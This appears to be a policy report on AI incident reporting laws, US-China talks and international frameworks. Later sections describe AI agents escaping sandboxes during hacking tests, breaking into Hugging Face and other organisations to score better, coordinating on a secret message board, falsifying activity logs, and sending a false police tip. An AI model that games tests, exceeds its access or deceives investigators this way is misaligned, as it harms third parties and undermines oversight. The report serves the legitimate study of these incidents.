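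Senate negotiators have discussed a much stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September Reuters report about a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating the bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and had published no text.

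A power to block releases would fully count as a harder measure, and senators were discussing one less than a year after California adopted its reporting law. CSIS's account of Washington's change of mood suggests that alarm about one model's capabilities moved politicians more than the reporting laws had, although the timing also fits the hope that reporting leads to stronger rules. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, then briefly considered a mandatory government review before settling on the voluntary scheme in the June order.

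Anthropic voluntarily told the public about Mythos, and most of the alarm came from what the model could do. The disclosure could count as a success for transparency, but a better test of reporting would be a bill whose sponsors cited a particular report filed under SB 53.

### Who gets to make the rules

Most of the serious federal proposals would also override state laws (preemption). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a very broad version, a ten-year pause on state AI laws, from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act is narrower. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how people sell and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law would be among those most affected. Other laws would be harder to classify. For instance, a state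 could probably still control how a company offers a chatbot to children, but a rule that forced the company to retrain the model might count as regulating development.

The Trump administration wants a single, light federal standard. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Government Technology reported that states that did not comply could lose federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws.

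Companies say that following many different state laws is expensive and slows development. The George Washington University centre counted nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states and 150 enacted, so the complaint has some merit for AI law in general. It is weaker for frontier safety, where three states have adopted nearly the same text. A developer that has written a framework for California would need few changes for New York. The main additional costs would come from the faster reports, the registrations and the Illinois audit.

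State officials reply that Congress has not done the job. Before signing the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said many in Washington were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. He also called on the states to build a national framework themselves. Hochul said the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI.

Critics in Washington object both to overriding state AI laws and to what Congress would put in their place. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours of its release and that unions and consumer advocates opposed it. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's audits were stricter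 than anything a state had enacted, so some of its opponents apparently either wanted far more or did not think the audits were worth the loss of state power.

The state laws offer a compromise that would not require an override. California can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. New York can do the same but wants a copy of each report. The Illinois bill sets a higher bar, because the federal rule must also include equivalent audits. A developer could then file one report under one set of rules, and a state would keep the right to go further. (The states are less generous to their own cities. California bars local governments from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.)

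Even if Congress does nothing, courts might also limit the state laws, because the Constitution restricts how far a state can burden commerce beyond its borders. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's law may be more likely to survive such a challenge because, unlike SB 53, it applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

The dispute over state laws matters because a federal law could replace stronger state rules with a weaker one. The federal cigarette label described earlier did harm mainly by preventing states from requiring anything better. A federal AI law that overrode state laws and contained only reporting duties could have a similar effect. One that let the government block dangerous models would be stricter than any current state law, even with an override. Much therefore depends on which provisions survive the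 negotiations, and audit requirements often have not. A three-year pause would also be long, since states took little more than nine months to go from California's reporting law to compulsory audits in Illinois.

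## What rival governments have agreed about AI incidents and testing

A national law has little effect on a model that a company trains and runs in a rival country. The United States and China, whose companies build the most advanced models, agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for telling each other about incidents. They have not publicly said what counts as an incident, and neither has promised to restrict what its developers do.

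The agreement fits the idea that rivals will accept reporting before they accept limits. But an earlier comparison of the two countries' policy documents found more overlap on audits and licensing than on disclosure, which is some evidence against that idea.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents in their original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The collection dates from April 2024 and includes government policies, technical standards, company white papers and the reports companies publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells people at home.

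The researchers went through each document line by line and tagged 430 passages that described a risk or a way of governing AI, using categories adapted from AGORA, a database of AI policies. Two of them then independently graded the overlap on each topic. They graded it strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often the coders agreed, so it is hard to know how many grades were borderline.

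| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users cannot see how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
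| Weak | Privacy | Information disclosure; risk assessments; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

These results don't list incident reporting separately. Taken at face value, the grades suggest that the US and China were closer on some of the harder measures than on transparency, though this is much less surprising in light of the passages on which the grades are based.

The licensing category covered both asking a regulator for permission and notifying one. The main American example was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main Chinese example was a register where providers file their algorithms and security assessments with the internet regulator. Much of the overlap on "licensing" therefore involved telling a government what a developer had built, which is closer to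 reporting.

American companies had promised outside audits partly because the testers would be independent, while the Chinese company Alibaba, in a white paper, presented a neutral third party as an option for providers that could not do the audits themselves.

Both governments also wanted models tested before release, but for different things. Biden's order focused on whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, while Chinese tests mostly examined the content of a model's output. One state-linked Chinese benchmark put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography, though a later version renamed the category to refer to red lines. The two governments could have signed a statement endorsing pre-release tests and then run tests with few questions in common.

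The results on transparency are similar. Both sides worried that users could not see how AI systems worked, but their overlap on disclosure as a remedy was weak.

The study also reflects the situation in early 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese documents included two proposed AI laws that scholars and other experts had drafted but the government had not adopted. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not show how a policy works in practice, and that the areas of common ground are not necessarily those where talks would do the most good.

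A more important limit for diplomacy is that the documents mostly describe what a government wants from its own companies. A Chinese official may want Alibaba to register its models in Beijing but not in Washington. Overlap between the documents could help two governments understand each other's rules, but it is weak evidence that they would accept duties towards each other.

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), the policy version of the study, left out topics that seemed too sensitive. Its first recommendation was that the two governments discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep such models away from non-state groups.

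### What the scientists asked for

Scientists from China and Western countries have agreed on far more than their governments have. They meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and in September 2024 they issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). It sets out its own sequence of steps:

1. Each state gives a domestic authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks.
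2. These authorities write a joint contingency plan for severe incidents and commit to model registration, disclosures, incident reporting and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response.
3. An international body makes sure that states adopt these measures. Over time it could also check compliance, and states could deny market access to those that fall short.
4. In the longer term, an international regime prevents the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

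The scientists wanted states to adopt stricter domestic rules without waiting for the later steps. They asked states to require independent audits before a model's release, with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Developers of the most capable models would also have to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve that case before the developer trained the model further.

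The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They signed as individuals, and the statement binds no government or company. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings Track II. An earlier IDAIS statement, from Beijing, listed red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves without human approval and deceiving regulators.

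These statements show that prominent experts on both sides can accept the same fairly specific text, including limits, but they are weak evidence of what governments would accept. People who attend a meeting on catastrophic risk are probably more worried about it than most of their colleagues, and they would not have to enforce the rules or explain them to a legislature.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

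The two governments had sometimes cooperated on AI before 2026. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023. In 2024 they held one round of official talks in Geneva and also agreed that AI should not control decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, China did not sign the statement that other governments issued at the Seoul summit that year.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, according to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, the Associated Press reported in *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). He said moving "from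 opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. The United States left its chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out removed the most obvious thing to bargain over and probably made a quick agreement easier.

Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments then published separate summaries. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American summary, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one, which lists AI seventh of eight items.

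The next table compares these summaries and what officials have said since.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention of a new term |
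| Testing before release | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices | Not in the public summary |
| Global rules | The dialogue must not lead to them | The two countries should discuss them |

The sentences on the dialogue and the channel are almost identical, so officials presumably negotiated the wording. The difference over names matters little in practice, although it is odd that the governments gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on a name.

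The disagreement about global rules is more serious. Within days of the agreement, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). That ruled out one of the stronger arrangements the agreement might have led to. A month later, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). Wang's position committed China to little, because he did not say which rules he had in mind and could expect the Americans to refuse.

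Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan in a speech on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* adds that either government could use the channel to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. The September summaries had not mentioned speed or whose models the alerts would cover.

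Exchanging best practices is a much smaller step than sharing information about models before they are deployed. American officials could explain how they test whether a model helps with biological weapons without revealing how any particular model performed. Even that requires care, because an explanation of how to detect a dangerous ability can come close to instructions for building it. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and would share a technique that made a rival's model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

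Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen later in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that Bessent said humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included this commitment in a written statement after the talks. It would limit conduct, which would make it a stronger measure than the channel, but it is difficult to rely on because only one side has described it.

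### What an alert would involve

The day before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the two governments had not made public what kind of incident requires an alert, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert.

A real incident shows why the trigger for an alert matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have called this a serious incident involving an American model and sent an alert, or they might equally have decided that health statistics did not affect national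 security. Australia, the country affected, is not part of the channel.

Choosing staff is partly a question of expertise. A diplomat on night duty may not be able to tell whether a message describes a software fault or a model spreading between data centres, while an engineer may not have the authority to pass it on. Once a message arrives, the receiving government would probably want enough technical detail to find the model on its own networks, but the sender might hesitate to reveal so much about what its model can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

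Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. As a precedent, he cites the Cold War crisis lines, which were meant to prevent similar mistakes. Alerting the other side should reduce the danger, but a badly informed government could increase it by staying silent.

Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI agent inside a power company's network. They put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30% and the chance of an accident at 70%. They also expect Beijing to send an alert after 90% of accidents, and to send a false one as cover in 30% of attacks. If an alert arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

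(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%.

If no alert arrives, the figure rises to 75%. Before the channel existed, the lack of an alert would have given no information, so the figure would have stayed at 30%.

Now suppose that Beijing learns of only some accidents in time, and so sends an alert after 50% of them. If no alert comes, American officials should put the chance of an attack at 37.5%. If they still assumed that Beijing sends alerts after 90% of accidents, their estimate would be twice as high.

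The same could happen in reverse, and American officials may well know less than their Chinese counterparts. No federal law requires frontier developers to report incidents, and California normally allows 15 days, while China's cybersecurity rules allow only hours for the incidents they cover. Governments can alert each other quickly only if companies report to them quickly, which is a good argument for a national reporting law whether or not it leads to stricter rules. This also supports the IDAIS scientists' sequence, which puts domestic authorities first.

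### Wider forums

Several international bodies bring in more countries, but none of them obliges a government or a company to report an AI incident.

The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in February 2025, comes closest in subject matter. It has 29 criteria for describing what happened, which system was involved and what harm resulted. Governments don't have to adopt it, and China is not an OECD member. The framework could still make later agreements easier, because two authorities can compare incidents only if they record similar facts. The OECD also hosts the G7's voluntary reporting framework, which covers developers' safety practices rather than individual incidents.

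The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes research, and the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss policy. Both include countries that have no frontier developers but would feel the effects of an AI accident.

A network of government institutes that evaluate AI began work in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. The members run joint tests and compare methods, which is some of what Bessent hopes to do with China, but they don't have to share their findings about unreleased models with one another.

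In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented it mainly as a way to coordinate national rules and spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries. The proposal did not include any reporting requirements.

According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. While that remains US policy, a direct agreement between the two powers is more likely than any of these bodies to produce a reporting duty that binds them both.

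### A base for more, or a token

The channel is a confidence-building measure, an exchange of information between rivals meant to reduce fear and misreading without limiting what either side may do. People who think it could lead to stronger agreements mostly point to the habits and offices that may develop around it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the summit's working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought other countries might copy the notification mechanism.

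Sheehan makes the most developed case for modest steps, but he does not expect them to lead to a treaty. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now and would be a bonus if they happened. In his view, each country will make AI safer because its own security requires it, and talks can help by spreading good methods and correcting the assumption that the other side is ignoring safety. He argues that talks can do this without trust, since experts can usually tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk.

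That is plausible, but a government can understand a danger very well and keep racing because it expects its rival to do the same. Sheehan concedes that knowing how seriously the other side takes a risk does not guarantee that it will act, and that his approach may prove insufficient. He also wants American officials to walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for chips. This would stop China from using the talks to bargain for chips, but it would also rule out one of the few trades that might persuade China to accept a burdensome limit.

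A sceptic would say the two leaders wanted something to announce. Jeffrey Prescott, writing on the same Carnegie blog, said the governments and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action" and that the summit might be remembered as a fatal blunder. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and the channel let him respond to public alarm about AI without adding any.

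Trump's remark two months later about joint guardrails is slight evidence for the more hopeful reading. But two months is very little time for a channel to change anyone's mind, and no written text accompanied the remark.

A channel for serious incidents might also go unused for years, which would leave it little chance to build trust through repeated small steps. Neither government would learn much about the other, because a lack of reports could mean either that nothing had happened or that somebody was hiding something. Regular drills would at least show that somebody answers. Reports of embarrassing near misses would reveal more, since they are the kind of risky signal that Kydd thought could reassure a rival.

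## How AI reporting systems have worked so far

American officials can alert Beijing to an AI incident only if somebody notices it and tells them. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The public learned of these break-ins from the companies, a victim and a British government tester, not from legally required reports.

### Voluntary reports to the OECD

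The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework opened in February 2025. Organisations answer 39 questions about how they find and reduce risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counted 24 submissions by late November 2025, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees and three from firms with fewer than ten.

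By then, 57 countries had joined the group of governments supporting the process, so governments have endorsed it far more readily than companies have used it. Chinese developers cannot take part, because the framework is open only to organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or a related partnership, or that follow the OECD's recommendation on AI.

*G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the first 20 reports, found that many organisations attack their own systems to look for weaknesses. Developers of highly capable models have set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but only some of the larger ones are trying out watermarks or other technical labels. Several participants found that filling in the form had helped their technical, legal and executive staff settle who was responsible for what, a benefit that a company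 could get without publishing anything.

The reports are hard to compare, which makes them less useful to outsiders. They run from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, one focused on particular models, and ten did some of each. Bogen and colleagues also found uncertainty about who the reports were for, and recommend stronger checks on the information.

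Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could punish honesty and discourage organisations from reporting. They have a point, since a firm that admits a weakness might rank below one that leaves it out. But if nobody can compare the reports, careless firms have little reason to improve.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks nine AI developers using 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence comes from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven reviewers grade each company in each domain from A to F against a fixed standard, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averages their grades. The table shows the July 2026 results for four of the domains.

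| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F |
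| Mistral | F | D− | F | F | F |

All nine companies did better on information sharing than on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping very powerful systems under control. This fits the idea that disclosure is easier to get than restraint, but it is only rough evidence because reviewers may have been stricter in some domains than in others. The institute is also a campaign group, and it gives companies credit for answering its survey.

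The index contains more troubling evidence about whether disclosure leads to stronger commitments. As American and European legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks. Over a similar period, the first four weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Rivalry is a more likely cause than the disclosure rules, since some of these companies made pausing depend on what competitors did.

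High marks for testing did not prevent accidents either. OpenAI scored highest in the risk assessment domain, partly because of its broad range of tests. Its agents escaped from one of those tests within weeks of 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

Published frameworks let critics check whether companies follow them. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. If true, this would breach California's SB 53. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published the framework.

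### The break-in at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, the models escaped the closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to do better on the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and 700 had joined the attack.

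Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

California's SB 53 was the only American law in force that might have required a report of the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the law's trigger for deceptive models excludes behaviour during a test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. So few events are reportable that officials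 cannot easily tell whether a company is obeying it.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes. But the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, nor do they require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's account and an investigation it chose to allow. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined events between 26 June and 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore covers the agents' conduct in some detail but includes almost nothing about the company's. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a separate May incident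 in which agents hijacked a German website.

Even so, the public learned far more from this limited investigation than it would have from a brief, confidential report to California. If the legislature only lowered the threshold, officials would hear about more incidents, but the public might learn no more about any of them.

### How long Anthropic took to find its incidents

OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own past tests for similar behaviour two days later. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already had an agreement to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) could not establish how they used it.

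Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its testing partner's systems should have been sealed off from the internet but were not. The review missed a fourth incident, and staff found the missing test records in August while preparing material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

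In October it disclosed a set of lesser incidents. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but could not load it. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. In another, a model trying out randomly selected websites sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

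| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one organisation on 30 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October |
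| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Most of the delay in reporting the break-ins also came before the company knew about them. It took about three months to find the earliest of the first three break-ins and about seven months to find the fourth, but it contacted the first three victims within three days of finding out.

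Reporting deadlines would have made little difference here, because they run from when the developer learns of an incident. A duty to monitor tests properly would have helped more. If somebody had noticed the visa application in May, Anthropic might have prevented the 19 in August. But a duty to monitor constrains how a company works, so making reports timely may require going beyond reporting.

Monitoring is difficult at this scale. Anthropic used Claude to review the 481 million records, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may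 have happened over the summer.

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. It listed the visa applications and the police tip under "submitting a sensitive form on a real website". State Department officials and the Philadelphia police supplied much of the detail that made the incidents newsworthy.

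### The federal response

Until October, the Trump administration had mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them when it unveiled the September accord.

The visa applications led to the first action by the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," it warned (quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026). No federal statute defined the terms of this demand or set a penalty for failing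 to comply. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to follow.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published more precise guidance the next day. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting. Under these practices, developers should tell affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They should also run drills, preserve evidence, and strengthen their controls before restarting agents after an incident.

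The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaches its operator's limits or undermines human oversight. The action counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, and whether the agent is being trained, tested or used. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking do not count. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

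This definition is much wider than California's. The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies, and Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the visa applications do too. The hypothetical model that emailed a real haulage firm might also qualify, because the guidance lists unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example. The open network connection would have counted as a near miss.

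It is less clear whether the guidance covers Anthropic's three break-ins. The company had told its models to attack a target and had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. The guidance would probably still cover the models' actions, since its examples include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. But it uses the word "uninstructed", and a developer could argue that a model in that position was following instructions.

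American officials have a broad definition that companies can ignore and a narrow one that companies must obey. A legislature could fairly easily copy the federal wording into a statute, but companies would probably resist it more if it created a legal duty.

### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI's policy brief of 18 September recommends seven changes to the reporting laws in American states and the EU. The right-hand column applies them to the events of 2026.

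| Proposal | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the irregular activity it noticed in May |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face attack could have been reportable in California |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could not have kept its own decisions out of the investigation |
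| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Every developer would have records to search, as Anthropic did |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Companies would have had less to fear from telling regulators early |
| Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons | Rivals would not have had to rely on OpenAI's public account |

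Several of these go beyond reporting. An independent investigation is like an audit after something has gone wrong, and a duty to fix failures directly constrains conduct. GovAI seems to have concluded that reports are of limited use unless somebody can investigate them and require changes.

Near misses would be the hardest to manage. A developer running hundreds of millions of tests could find far more events that carried a foreseeable risk than an office with a small staff could read. In the federal guidance, the agencies ask companies to score incidents and near misses by severity, but they list common severity scores as future work.

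Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that even an improved law for frontier developers would miss a growing share of the risk. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anybody can run it, and the developer may never see what goes wrong. They want reporting duties to extend to the companies that build on and deploy these models. They also warn that no standards exist for incident reports, and that training can give a model an incentive to mislead investigators. In the Hugging Face case, the agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

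### Candour and liability

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack although California did not require it to. The state's attorney general then opened an investigation. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit may well be justified, since another company suffered a break-in. But lawyers at other developers may now advise them to put less in writing.

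Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, Anthropic had an incentive to keep quiet in July. Neither of the two victims it reached had noticed the intrusion, so an outsider was unlikely to discover it. Anthropic reported it anyway, without any promise of leniency. OpenAI's announcement may have made silence look worse, and a company that markets itself as careful has a reputation to protect. Either motive could be weaker at another company or in a month without such an announcement.

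It is also impossible to know how many companies found problems but did not disclose them. In July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that other companies may have had failures they did not report. By mid-October, Google and Meta had also disclosed break-ins.

In November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a news page run by the software company Emergent. This is a move towards the safe harbour that GovAI recommends. Aviation has long given similar protection to people who report promptly. But a federal agency's promise not to punish a company would not by itself stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

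A better safe harbour might protect the report but not the conduct it describes. A court could refuse to admit the report as evidence but still hear a case built on server logs, witnesses and the victim's own records. Companies would have less reason to leave things out of their reports, and victims could still seek compensation. This would help less when the company holds nearly all the evidence, as is often the case with frontier models.

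### Testing before release

The US testing centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has voluntary agreements with five leading developers. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If political staff can influence how the centre's technical experts use test results, developers may be less willing to share unreleased models, and the public has less reason to trust a favourable finding.

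In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during a hacking exercise. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it had not told the models to avoid the internet and was unsure when the agent realised that its actions were real.

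The case was both a success and a failure for outside testing. A government body found alarming behaviour and told the public without waiting for the developer to do so, but its own test had exposed outsiders to the model. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. The American state laws require developers to report incidents, so it is unclear who would have to report one that occurred in a government's test. The federal guidance does at least address organisations that evaluate models as well as those that train them.

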